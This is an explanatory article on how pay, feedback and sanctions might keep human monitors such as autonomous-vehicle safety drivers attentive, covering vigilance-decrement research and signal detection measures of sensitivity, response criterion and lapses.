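# Pay, feedback and accountability as ways to keep human monitors attentive, from the vigilance laboratory to the safety driver

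## What is a safety driver asked to do, and how is monitoring performance measured?

A safety driver is paid to sit in an automated test vehicle, watch the road and the system, and take control when needed. Companies that develop self-driving cars employ safety drivers because the software still makes mistakes and because most places that allow tests on public roads have required a human supervisor. Engineers call taking control from the automation a takeover. The job is hard because the driver must stay attentive even though takeovers are seldom needed.

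Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring, which they call vigilance, since the Second World War, and employers have tried to keep people attentive with money, feedback, supervision and the threat of punishment. Uber's test fleet in Tempe, Arizona, already had bonuses, dismissal rules and cameras when one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Such measures may make people better at monitoring, or they may only change how readily people respond and who takes the blame afterwards. To find out which, researchers first have to measure people's ability to detect signals separately from their readiness to respond.

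### The job

Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. The companies wanted long driving experience, quick reactions and good habits; 16 of the 26 had driven for gig platforms and eight had driven taxis. Their cars could manage most driving on city streets. In situations they could not handle, some cars would hand control back to the driver, while others would pull over or enter some other safe state and leave it to the driver to step in. Neither kind could cope with everything, so the driver's main duty was to constantly judge how risky the scene was and whether the car could deal with it alone, and to take over before the danger arrived.

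Drivers usually cannot predict when the car will need them. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) lists the main threats to their readiness as passive fatigue (weariness from having too little to do), distraction, over-reliance on the automation and long hours at the wheel. Better software does not obviously help. Bainbridge (1983), writing mostly about process plants, pointed out that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be.

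When a safety driver does need to take over, there is little time to do it. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver-assistance systems. These were not paid safety drivers, but they had a similar task of supervision. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those, the time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to meet at their present speeds) fell lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Some of this follows from the choice of cases, since a closing gap keeps closing until somebody brakes. Even so, a safety driver has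 to act early enough to allow for a second or so in which the time to collision is still falling.

The occupation is shrinking in some places. In November 2026 Uber, Nuro and Lucid began testing robotaxis around Palo Alto with nobody at the wheel, after about a year with a safety operator in every car. Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver From Their Bay Area*, reports that only six companies may test without a driver on California's roads. Elsewhere the job continues, and it is not always quiet. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025 from sudden braking and swerving. Some of the hard braking at Zoox happened because the system detected things that were not there. Such stops are obvious without vigilance, but drivers need it to notice when the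 car is continuing smoothly towards something it has not recognised.

### Mackworth's clock

The experimental study of monitoring began with a problem among British aircrews hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. They had to watch a radar screen for small blips throughout long flights. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Research Council, recounts that these observers missed more and more blips as the watch went on, despite extensive training and obvious motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

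Mackworth built a stand-in for the radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face in equal steps, one a second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. The observer had to report each double jump. These occurred about 12 times per half-hour according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, or 12 times in 20 minutes according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, so roughly one step in every 100 to 150 was a signal. Accuracy dropped by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more gradually through the rest of a two-hour session.

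Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement, and many laboratories have reproduced it. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, shows curves from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, the detection rate fell from roughly 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from about 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and 120 in the other. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes.

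It is unclear how far these figures apply to watching the road from a test vehicle. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and also found that nearly all of the loss occurred within about 35 minutes, but that the loss was small when the signal was stationary, such as a spot of light. He assumed, without testing it, that the larger losses with moving displays, including Mackworth's clock, came from tired eyes as well as failing attention. He also complained that the subjects had hardly any practice, unlike someone who does the job for a living. But people detect a larger share of signals when signals come often, and the clock's double jump every two minutes or so is surely far more frequent than the moments when a mature test vehicle needs rescuing, so monitoring the road may well be harder.

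Mackworth also tested other conditions, some of which bear on incentives. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance fully. Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. A third group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and was told to be on high alert at that point. According to Shalev, the danger zone made no difference. Waiting for the message made performance worse overall, but detections rose sharply once it arrived.

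Shalev concludes that people lack the capacity to keep performance up over long periods. The telephone group fits that conclusion badly, because its members recovered without rest. It is less clear why the call helped, since it both urged them on and broke up a monotonous hour. *The vigilance decrement* attributes the recovery to the interruption, and adds that urging subjects to be especially attentive had no effect.

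### Separating sharpness from readiness

All of these results are percentages of signals detected, which are a poor measure of ability on their own because an observer who pressed the key at every step of the clock would catch every double jump. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s and brought into vigilance research in the early 1960s, also counts responses to non-signals. Responding to a signal is a hit, and not responding is a miss. Responding when there is no signal is a false alarm, and not responding is a correct rejection. For a safety driver, the signal is a situation that the automation is about to get wrong, and the response is a takeover. A false alarm is a takeover in a situation the automation would have handled correctly.

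*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes signal detection theory, which treats each event as giving the observer some amount of evidence. Signals give more on average than non-signals, but both vary, so plotting how often each amount occurs produces two overlapping bell curves. The observer picks a cut-off and responds whenever the evidence exceeds it. Two numbers describe performance. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the centres. A high criterion is conservative, meaning that the observer needs a lot of evidence before responding.

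Nobody can see the curves, but the hit and false-alarm rates reveal them, provided that both curves are normal and equally wide. Measure evidence in standard deviations from the centre of the non-signal curve, and call the cut-off k. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.023) is about −2. The false-alarm rate is the part of the non-signal curve beyond k, so z(false-alarm rate) = −k. The signal curve has its centre at d′, so z(hit rate) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

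d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Adding them, and taking minus one half of the sum, gives k − d′/2, which is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

These formulas are in current use, for instance in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026).

A monitor might begin a watch with 84% hits (z about 1) and 2.3% false alarms (z about −2). Sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the two z-scores, about 3.0, and the response criterion, c, is about 0.5. Later in the watch, hits have fallen to 69% (z about 0.5). Explaining the drop also requires the false alarm rate. If false alarms have fallen too, to 0.6% (z about −2.5), d′ is still 3.0 and c has risen to 1.0, so the monitor can tell signals from non-signals as well as before but is more reluctant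 to report them. If false alarms have risen to 6.7% (z about −1.5), c is still 0.5 and d′ has fallen to 2.0, so the monitor has become worse at telling signals from non-signals.

The last two columns of the table show the rates as counts over 15,000 steps of a clock, or a little over four hours of watching. One step in 150 is a signal.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Signals caught, of 100 | False alarms given |
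|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of watch | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.5 | 84 | about 340 |
| Later, stricter criterion | 69% | 0.6% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 69 | about 90 |
| Later, lower sensitivity | 69% | 6.7% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 69 | about 1,000 |

Even a fresh monitor gives four false alarms for every signal caught, because non-signals are so much more common. A stricter criterion for reporting a signal removes most of these false alarms, so a monitor who grows more conservative is not necessarily making less effort. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that subjects may be correctly learning how rare the signals are. In a test car, unlike in the laboratory, one error is much worse than the other, since a needless takeover spoils a few seconds of data and a missed one can kill somebody.

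The remedies differ too. A monitor whose criterion has drifted upwards may need only a reason to respond more readily, and a bonus for hits or a change of instructions could supply it. Offer the same bonus to a monitor whose sensitivity has fallen, and the likely result is more takeovers of every kind, needless ones included. Rest, a shorter watch or a clearer display would seem the better bet there. (A monitor may also stop taking in the task altogether for a spell, a lapse, which can pass for either change in the figures, and researchers still dispute how often d′ truly falls.)

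The two measures are easy to confuse, even for specialists. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1961 symposium at which a participant reported that observers made more correct detections and fewer false ones with daily practice, and supposed that their criteria had become stricter. The psychologist Donald Broadbent disagreed, explaining that a stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, so a rise in hits with a fall in false alarms means that d′ has increased.

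Many studies report the criterion as β instead of c. β is the height of the signal curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the non-signal curve there, and its natural logarithm equals c multiplied by d′. In the worked example, β starts at about 4.5 and rises to about 20 when the criterion tightens. When only sensitivity falls, β drops to about 2.7 although c stays the same, and a reader who looked only at β would wrongly conclude that the monitor had become more willing to respond.

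Monitoring performance is much harder to measure on a public road, because traffic does not divide into countable events and nobody knows for certain after a takeover what the car would have done. Employers also shift the criterion for taking over. The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* describes Project Rodeo, a Tesla team that the company trained to push its driving software to the limit. Drivers with such orders will presumably let situations continue that others would cut short, so their late takeovers don't show that they are slow to see danger. Chu and colleagues likewise found tension between companies' and drivers' inclinations over the transfer of control.

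### Levers, levels and slopes

An employer can try to improve monitoring in several ways. Payoffs attach gains and losses to hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, and the full set is called a payoff matrix. Feedback, which the older literature calls knowledge of results, tells monitors how well they are detecting signals. Supervision makes them answerable to someone who is watching, in person or through a camera, and sanctions add the prospect of dismissal or prosecution. A higher flat wage, unlike contingent pay, does not depend on measured performance, so it would have to work by attracting better people or giving them more to lose. Any of these could in principle change d′, c, or whether the person is attending in the first place.

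A study that reports only average detection rates cannot show whether a bonus raised performance throughout the watch or prevented it from declining. Suppose that monitors without a bonus fall steadily from 80% detections to 60% over an hour. If a group with a bonus fell steadily from 90% to 70%, the bonus would have raised the overall level but left the decline unchanged. A group whose bonus kept it at 80% for the whole hour would have the same 80% average, but no decline.

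Robison and colleagues argue that any study of a measure meant to improve vigilance has to test both whether it raises overall performance and whether it slows the decline over time, because theories of the decline disagree about which effects are possible. If monitoring uses up a limited resource that only rest restores, an incentive may raise performance throughout the task but should not change how fast it declines. If attention instead drifts to other concerns because the task offers too little in return, an incentive might also slow the decline.

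However, monitoring can be steady over time without being good. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people spent several hours watching complicated displays with 6 to 36 places where a signal might appear. Their performance declined little or not at all, but it was far from perfect throughout. For a safety driver, the overall level of performance probably matters more than how quickly it declines. If the laboratory timings hold in a car, the decline is over within about half an hour, and a driver who stays at the wheel for several hours spends most of that time performing at the lower level. An incentive that only delayed the decline by twenty minutes would improve monitoring for very little of the shift.

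## How can a study tell sharper detection from readier responding?

A researcher can in principle tell sharper detection from readier responding by counting hits and false alarms with and without a bonus, then checking whether d′ (sensitivity) or c (response bias) changes. But researchers have applied these measures to the vigilance decrement since 1963 and still disagree about which one changes during an ordinary watch without incentives. The dispute matters for pay and discipline because it bears on which problem a bonus would have to correct.

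### Fast events and a remembered standard

The first two experiments on the question contradicted each other. *The vigilance decrement* reports that Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a rising criterion and no loss of sensitivity (d′). In the same year, J. F. Mackworth and M. M. Taylor asked people to watch for brief pauses in a smoothly moving clock hand and found that d′ fell. By 1970 a review had listed more than ten studies in which d′ held steady and several in which it fell, most of which used the same clock.

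In 1977, Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies proposed a way to reconcile these results. They sorted vigilance tasks by the sense involved, the number of places to watch, the rate of events, and whether the observer has to remember a standard. In a simultaneous task, each event contains everything needed to judge it, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In a successive task, the observer must compare each event with a memory, as when both lights are slightly dimmer than usual. They found that sensitivity fell only in successive tasks with fast events, at least one about every 2.5 seconds, and not in all of those. In other tasks, the decline in detections came from a change in the criterion.

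Parasuraman tested the rule in 1979. Four groups of listeners heard brief sounds, 15 or 30 a minute, for 45 minutes. In the simultaneous task, each sound was a burst of noise, and the signal was a tone hidden in it. In the successive task, each sound was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder tone. Listeners rated their confidence on a four-step scale after every sound, so he could estimate d′ from several cut-offs instead of one. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, but d′ fell only in the group that listened for louder tones at the fast rate. Parasuraman concluded that under other conditions the decline reflects changes in the response criterion.

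The rule did not hold up well. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 later studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority. They measured the loss as the difference between the first and last periods of the watch, divided by a measure of the random variation in each study. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces their averages. For tasks that depend on physical differences such as brightness, the loss was 0.72 where events were fast and successive, as the rule predicts. But it was 0.74 where they were fast and simultaneous, and 0.91 where they were slow and simultaneous, although the last figure comes from only seven conditions.

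A safety driver is hard to place in this scheme. Judging whether a car is behaving properly looks like a successive task, since the driver has to compare the car's speed and position with a remembered idea of good driving. But the scheme also needs an event rate, which traffic does not have, so it yields no firm prediction here.

### When false alarms are too rare to fall

The psychologists David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that many reported losses of sensitivity might not be real. In many recent vigilance tasks, people give so few false alarms from the start that the number can hardly fall when their criterion tightens. Only the hits drop, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

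Suppose that each block of trials contains 90 non-signals, and that in the first block an observer has a true hit rate of 84% (z about 1) and a true false-alarm rate of 0.6% (z about −2.5), so the true d′ is 3.5. In the second block the criterion, c, rises by half a unit. Hits fall to 69%, the true false-alarm rate falls to about 0.13% (z about −3), and d′ is still 3.5. With 90 non-signals, the expected number of false alarms is about a half in the first block and a tenth in the second, so the likeliest count in both is zero. Because z(0) is minus infinity, researchers replace a count of zero with a small number, commonly half a false alarm, which gives a rate of 0.6% in both blocks. As a result, d′ appears to fall from 3.5 to 3.0, although true sensitivity has not changed, and c appears to rise by only 0.25, half the true amount.

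To demonstrate the effect, Thomson, Besner and Smilek ran an online task lasting about 12 minutes. Words appeared one at a time, and people had to respond to four-legged animals (the signals), such as "llama". The other words were all everyday objects for one group, but for a second group they included lures, which were animals without four legs, such as "lobster". Each block of 100 words in the second group had 10 signals, 10 lures and 80 neutral words. People responded to the lures often enough that their false-alarm rate had room to fall. When the researchers counted responses to all words, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become more conservative. When they compared signals with lures alone, the conservative shift remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

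Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) objected to this analysis in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. Signal detection theory assumes two kinds of event, and the lures added a third. That allows two criteria, one between neutral words and lures and another between lures and signals, and three sensitivities. Even with the neutral words dropped from the calculation, participants still had to sit through them during the task. They also pointed out that people could do online vigilance tasks anywhere and in any company, and that nobody had shown these tasks to be equivalent to laboratory ones.

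They added that very low false-alarm rates distort measures of both the criterion and sensitivity. The example above supports this point, but the point does little to support the older findings. If both measures are unreliable when false alarms are near zero, such studies can neither establish a loss of sensitivity nor rule one out.

The same five critics then ran the word task in a laboratory with 130 students. Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, in *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, report that hits and false alarms fell over the watch and responses slowed, much as they had online. The results for sensitivity depended on the index and the setting. Online, sensitivity had fallen sharply when measured by A′, an alternative to d′ that many researchers adopted because it seemed not to require normal curves. In the laboratory, both A′ and d′ rose because the fall in false alarms outweighed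 the fall in hits. A version of A′ that counted only responses to lures had shown no reliable change online, but it also rose in the laboratory. Every measure of the criterion became more conservative in both settings.

Simulations described in *The vigilance decrement* help explain the disagreement. They show that A′ falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity stays the same, so the online fall in A′ may have been another effect of a shift in the criterion. An index that adds half an event to each count before the calculation was more reliable when false alarms were rare. Even so, if neither of two blocks contains a false alarm, we cannot tell whether the true false-alarm rate fell between them.

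Thomson, Besner and Smilek showed that a conservative shift can produce an apparent loss of sensitivity, but not that every reported loss arose that way. Parasuraman's listeners, for example, gave confidence ratings, which do not depend on a single very low false-alarm rate. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that rejecting sensitivity loss in all vigilance tasks would go too far, and notes that the title of Thomson, Besner and Smilek's paper limits the claim to "modern" tasks, which tend to be short and easy.

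### How lapses distort both measures

Rare false alarms make the false-alarm rate hard to estimate, but a longer or harder task can help by producing more of them. More trials do not solve the problem of lapses. Standard signal detection theory assumes that the observer takes in every event and compares it with the criterion, but somebody who is daydreaming, looking at a phone or briefly asleep does neither.

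The fresh monitor in the earlier example had 84% hits, 2.3% false alarms, a d′ of 3.0 and a c of 0.5. If the same monitor is inattentive 20% of the time, at random, and gives no responses during those lapses, both rates fall to four-fifths of what they were. Hits drop to 67% (z about 0.45) and false alarms to 1.8% (z about −2.1). The calculated d′ then falls to about 2.5 and the calculated c rises to about 0.8. A researcher would conclude that the monitor had become both less sharp and more reluctant to respond, although neither had changed while the monitor was attending.

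People may also respond at random during a lapse. If λ is the share of events that fall within lapses and g is the chance of a response during one, then

observed hit rate = (1 − λ) × attentive hit rate + λ × g

and the same equation holds for false alarms. Suppose that the monitor responds to one event in ten while absent. Hits are then 69% and false alarms 3.8%, which gives a d′ of about 2.3 and a c of about 0.6. False alarms have now gone up, so the result looks even more like a true loss of sensitivity.

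As Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, the model has four unknowns (sensitivity, criterion, lapse rate and guess rate), but a hit rate and a false-alarm rate supply only two numbers. Many combinations of the four unknowns therefore fit any given pair of rates equally well, and no formula can tell them apart from those rates alone.

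### Signals of different strengths

One way to address this problem is to vary the strength of the signals. An attentive observer may miss a faint signal but should catch an obvious one, whereas an observer whose attention has lapsed misses both. The share of "yes" responses plotted against signal strength forms an S-shaped psychometric curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve towards stronger signals, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve. An observer whose attention lapses 20% of the time and who never guesses cannot get above 80%, however obvious the signal. Guessing during lapses raises the bottom of the curve, because it produces "yes" responses even to events that look nothing like a signal.

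McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared these curves for 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual task. By the last block, the criterion was stricter, sensitivity was lower and lapses were more frequent.

The loss of sensitivity has been the hardest of these to reproduce. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, 2021) repeated the experiment online with 129 people, who judged whether the gap between two marks was wider than a set value. Between the first and last four minutes, it found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" evidence of lower sensitivity, the weakest grade on its scale. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, McCarley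 and Yamani, 2023) reports two further online experiments, with 102 and 192 people, which gave no strong evidence on sensitivity in either direction. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) attributes most of the decline in a preregistered replication to the criterion and lapses.

In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 participants judged gaps between marks amid flickering visual noise, at 40 trials a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but they found decisive evidence against such a loss, while the criterion, lapses and guessing all changed. They also reanalysed data from an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model.

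Most of these experiments come from one group of collaborators, but an independent team reached a similar result with a different task. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a commentary on McCarley and Yamani, reanalysed data from 553 people and found changes in criterion and lapse rate but not in sensitivity. It suggests that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to remember the standard gap, and that their memory of it may have become less precise while their eyesight stayed the same. That would revive part of the 1977 scheme, in which memory was one of the two conditions for a loss of sensitivity. If so, showing the standard again from time to time might help more than a bonus.

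Changes in the underlying quantities can also cancel each other out. In the cognitive monitoring task of Gyles and colleagues, 180 people saw four three-digit numbers every 1.5 seconds and judged whether they represented normal or malicious activity on a computer network. Hits and false alarms barely changed over 12 minutes. In the fitted model, however, lapses rose from about 5% to 7% of trials, while people became more accurate at estimating the average of the numbers. A researcher who looked only at hits would have missed the growing inattention.

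All of these lapse rates depend on the model used to estimate them, and they come from short tasks. In the network task, a fifth of the trials contained a signal. A safety driver watches for far rarer signals over several hours, so the percentages do not apply to safety drivers, although the method may.

### Asking for an answer every time

Skinner and Giesbrecht proposed a different kind of task in 2025. Images appear one after another, most for 800 milliseconds and about a tenth for 1,120, and the observer must spot the longer ones. They chose it because performance drops within about three minutes, so a researcher can produce the decline several times in one session and collect more data on each person. False alarms are rare in the standard version. Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest increasing them by changing the instructions, the share of long images or the rewards, all of which other researchers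 have used to shift the criterion. With so few targets, the task still cannot track attention from moment to moment.

In the first experiment of *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), 56 people had to respond only to long images, which made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the stream. Over time, d′ fell and the criterion rose. As the arithmetic above shows, lapses of attention alone would produce the same pattern, because people do nothing both when they are not attending and when they judge an image to be short.

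In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) removed that ambiguity by requiring a "short" or "long" answer to every image, so that failures to answer could be counted separately. These failures became more common over time, but they did not explain why the criterion again became stricter. Sensitivity showed no reliable change. Unrecorded lapses may explain the earlier fall in d′, but the second experiment also showed the images for about twice as long, and having to answer every couple of seconds may itself keep people engaged. An answer given without looking would also still count as a judgement.

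### Three targets for an incentive

An incentive might reduce lapses, lower the criterion or raise sensitivity. The table shows how each change alone would affect the figures for the monitor who is absent 20% of the time and never responds while absent. It assumes that an attentive monitor always catches an obvious signal.

| Effect of the incentive | Hits | False alarms | Apparent d′ | Apparent c | Obvious signals caught |
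|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 1.8% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Lapses stop | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| True criterion falls from 0.5 to 0 | 75% | 5.3% | 2.3 | 0.5 | 80% |
| True sensitivity rises from 3.0 to 4.0 | 75% | 0.5% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 80% |

Hits go up in every case, and by the same amount for readier responding and sharper detection. Those two differ in false alarms, which nearly triple with readier responding and fall by almost three-quarters with sharper detection. False alarms are not enough to identify an end to lapses, because a move from 67% hits and 1.8% false alarms to 84% and 2.3% could also come from somebody who was attending all along and became both sharper and readier to respond. Hits on obvious signals distinguish the two explanations, since somebody who was attending all along would have caught nearly all of those signals from the start.

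The last column may matter most for a safety driver. Suppose the car fails to slow for a person crossing directly ahead on a clear day. A driver with a low criterion and excellent judgement will still miss this failure during a lapse, so a bonus for prompt takeovers would help only if it also reduced lapses.

To tell the three effects apart, a study needs to randomly assign people to work with or without the incentive and record their hits and false alarms in each part of the watch. The non-signals need to be numerous and difficult enough to produce regular false alarms. The 1970 review recommended a false-alarm rate above 2% and signals faint enough to keep d′ between 1 and 2. Confidence ratings also help. To measure lapses, the study also needs either signals of several strengths, including some that no attentive person could miss, or a required response to every event. In a driving simulator,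 an experimenter could stage automation failures ranging from a slight drift in the lane to a failure to brake for a stationary lorry.

Each of these additions makes the task less like a real watch. The vigilance researcher Harry Jerison, quoted in *The vigilance decrement*, warned that deliberately inducing false alarms might remove the features that make a task suitable for studying sustained attention. Frequent obvious failures in a simulator would have a similar drawback, because they would teach drivers to expect trouble.

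Few studies collect all of this. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a recent review, finds that the field still relies too heavily on hit rates, accuracy and simple reaction times. An incentive study that also reports false alarms can show whether people just responded more often. Even then, a rise in d′ may mean that they were attending for more of the time rather than that they had become sharper.

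## Do payoffs sharpen detection or only change when people respond?

According to signal detection theory, payoffs should change the response criterion but not sensitivity (d′). Experimenters trust this enough to use payoffs to change how readily people respond. In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (2026), for example, one condition made the penalty for misses five times larger to bias observers towards reporting a stimulus. In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists put the theory to a harder test by varying the payoffs during long watches for rare signals. They found little sign of sharper detection, but the criterion often moved less than the theory predicted, or did not move at all.

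### The ideal criterion

A monitor who responds earns the value of a hit or incurs the cost of a false alarm. One who holds back incurs the cost of a miss or earns the value of a correct rejection. If "noise" stands for the absence of a signal, responding is the better bet when

P(signal, given the evidence) × (value of hit + cost of miss) > P(noise, given the evidence) × (value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm)

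These probabilities depend both on how common signals are and on how strongly the evidence points to one. Bayes' theorem separates the two influences. The ratio of the probabilities equals P(signal)/P(noise) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the same ratio of curve heights that β measures at the cut-off. The monitor therefore does best to respond whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

β* = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)]

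Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, derive the same result. The ideal cut-off follows from the relation between β and c:

c = ln β* / d′

Payoffs appear only in β*. The second formula takes the monitor's sensitivity as given, and no payoff changes it. In the first formula, a reward for a hit and an equal penalty for a miss are interchangeable because only their sum matters. Multiplying every reward and penalty by ten does not change β*, so in theory a bigger bonus scheme with the same proportions should not move the criterion.

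The table shows how an ideal monitor with a d′ of 3 would perform at four different weights on signals, when one event in 1,000 is a signal. The weight on signals is the sum of the value of a hit and the cost of a miss, divided by the sum of the value of a correct rejection and the cost of a false alarm. The last two columns are counts over 100,000 events.

| Weight on signals | β* | c | Hits | False alarms | Signals caught, of 100 | False alarms given |
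|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 2.3 | 21% | 0.007% | 21 | about 7 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.5 | 49% | 0.12% | 49 | about 120 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.77 | 77% | 1.2% | 77 | about 1,170 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 93% | 6.7% | 93 | about 6,700 |

With equal payoffs, the ideal monitor misses almost four signals in five, because doing so minimises total errors. Weighting signals 100 times more heavily raises the number caught from 21 to 77 without improving the monitor's ability to recognise a signal. To catch 77 and still give only seven false alarms, the monitor would need a d′ of about 4.5.

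If a safety driver made one such judgement every ten seconds, 100,000 events would take about 278 hours. The driver would make a needless takeover roughly every 39 hours with a weight of 1, four times an hour with a weight of 100, and 24 times an hour with a weight of 1,000. Four an hour seems tolerable if the only loss is a little test data. Shifting the criterion alone can therefore prevent a great deal of harm, as long as needless takeovers are safe and cause little disruption.

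### Paying and fining people during a watch

Levine tested these predictions with 72 people who listened for faint tones in continuous noise and had to identify each tone they heard. *The Effects of Values and Costs on the Detection and Identification* (1966) reports that performance fell over the watch, but d′ did not change with costs or time. Higher costs for misses and false alarms worsened detection, while the value of a correct detection had no effect. *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, Reece's 1973 master's thesis at McMaster University, adds that β rose during the session whatever the costs, but finished much higher when errors cost more. In another auditory experiment, published in 1968, d′ again stayed constant, β varied with costs and time, and higher costs for errors lowered detection.

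The constant d′ fits the theory. The effect of costs but not values is harder to explain, because the formula adds the value of a hit to the cost of a miss. The theory can explain the fall in detections. If a hit earns 10 points, a correct rejection earns nothing and either error costs 1 point, the payoff part of β* is 1/11. Raising the cost of both errors to 10 points increases it to 10/20, more than five times as large, so the ideal monitor responds less readily and catches fewer signals. An employer who punishes all errors more severely to encourage careful watching could also end up with fewer detections.

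Payoffs had much weaker effects in Williges's *The Role of Payoffs and Signal Ratios in Criterion Changes* (1971). Forty-eight people watched a luminous panel for an hour and reported changes in brightness that lasted longer than usual. Some saw one signal for every nine non-signals (a β* of 9 if the payoffs are equal), and others saw equal numbers (a β* of 1). The proportion of signals affected both hits and false alarms, but payoffs affected only false alarms, and only where signals were frequent. Williges had told people how common the signals were, whereas Levine had not. According to Reece, Williges thought this explained the disagreement, because Levine's listeners could base a criterion only on the payoffs.

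Payoffs made even less difference in a 1972 experiment by Guralnick, which Reece also describes. On every trial, over eight sessions, people said whether two lines were the same length. One group gained a point for each correct answer and lost a point for each error. The other gained 10 points for a hit and lost 10 for a miss, while correct rejections and false alarms still counted for only 1. The two groups performed almost identically, even though the second scheme divides β* by ten. For someone with a d′ of 2, that lowers the ideal criterion by about 1.15, which is a very large shift.

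However, Guralnick's points counted only toward a $25 prize for the highest scorer over the eight days, and Reece suggests that so small a chance of winning would motivate only a highly competitive person. The prize also made the real payoff matrix different from the one the experimenter announced, because a point matters only to somebody close to winning. The experiment is better evidence against prizes for the top scorer than against payoffs in general.

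### How far people are from the ideal

In Reece's own experiments, students earned $2 an hour with no bonus. They listened to a tone every 2.6 seconds and pressed a button when one was slightly louder, for 90 minutes a day on five consecutive days. About 1.2% of the tones were signals in one group and about 2.1% in another. If both kinds of error matter equally, β* is about 82 for the first group and 47 for the second.

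The students came nowhere near these values. In the first quarter of an hour on the first day, β was 3.7 in the group with rarer signals and 5.1 in the other. By the last quarter of an hour it had risen to 9.1 and 8.3. Of 60 readings over the five days, only one exceeded β*: a value of 177 at the very end of the last session in the group with rarer signals. (With false alarms so rare, such extremes deserve little trust.)

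This shortfall helped monitors catch more signals. At the start, the group with rarer signals had a d′ of about 1.8 and a β of 3.7, which implies that they caught a little over half the signals, with false alarms on about 5% of the other tones. A monitor with the same d′ who followed β* would have caught about 6% of the signals.

Dividing 82 by 3.7 gives 22, so these students responded as though catching a signal mattered about 22 times as much as avoiding a false alarm. They may instead have overestimated how common signals were. Each session began with ten minutes of practice in which 8.7% of the tones were signals, and Reece told the students only that the proportion would be lower afterwards. The data cannot separate these explanations, because the formula multiplies rarity and payoffs together.

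Winterfeldt and Edwards describe a similar shortfall in ordinary detection experiments, where signals are far more frequent. When the payoffs or the proportion of signals favoured one response, observers chose it less often than an ideal observer would.

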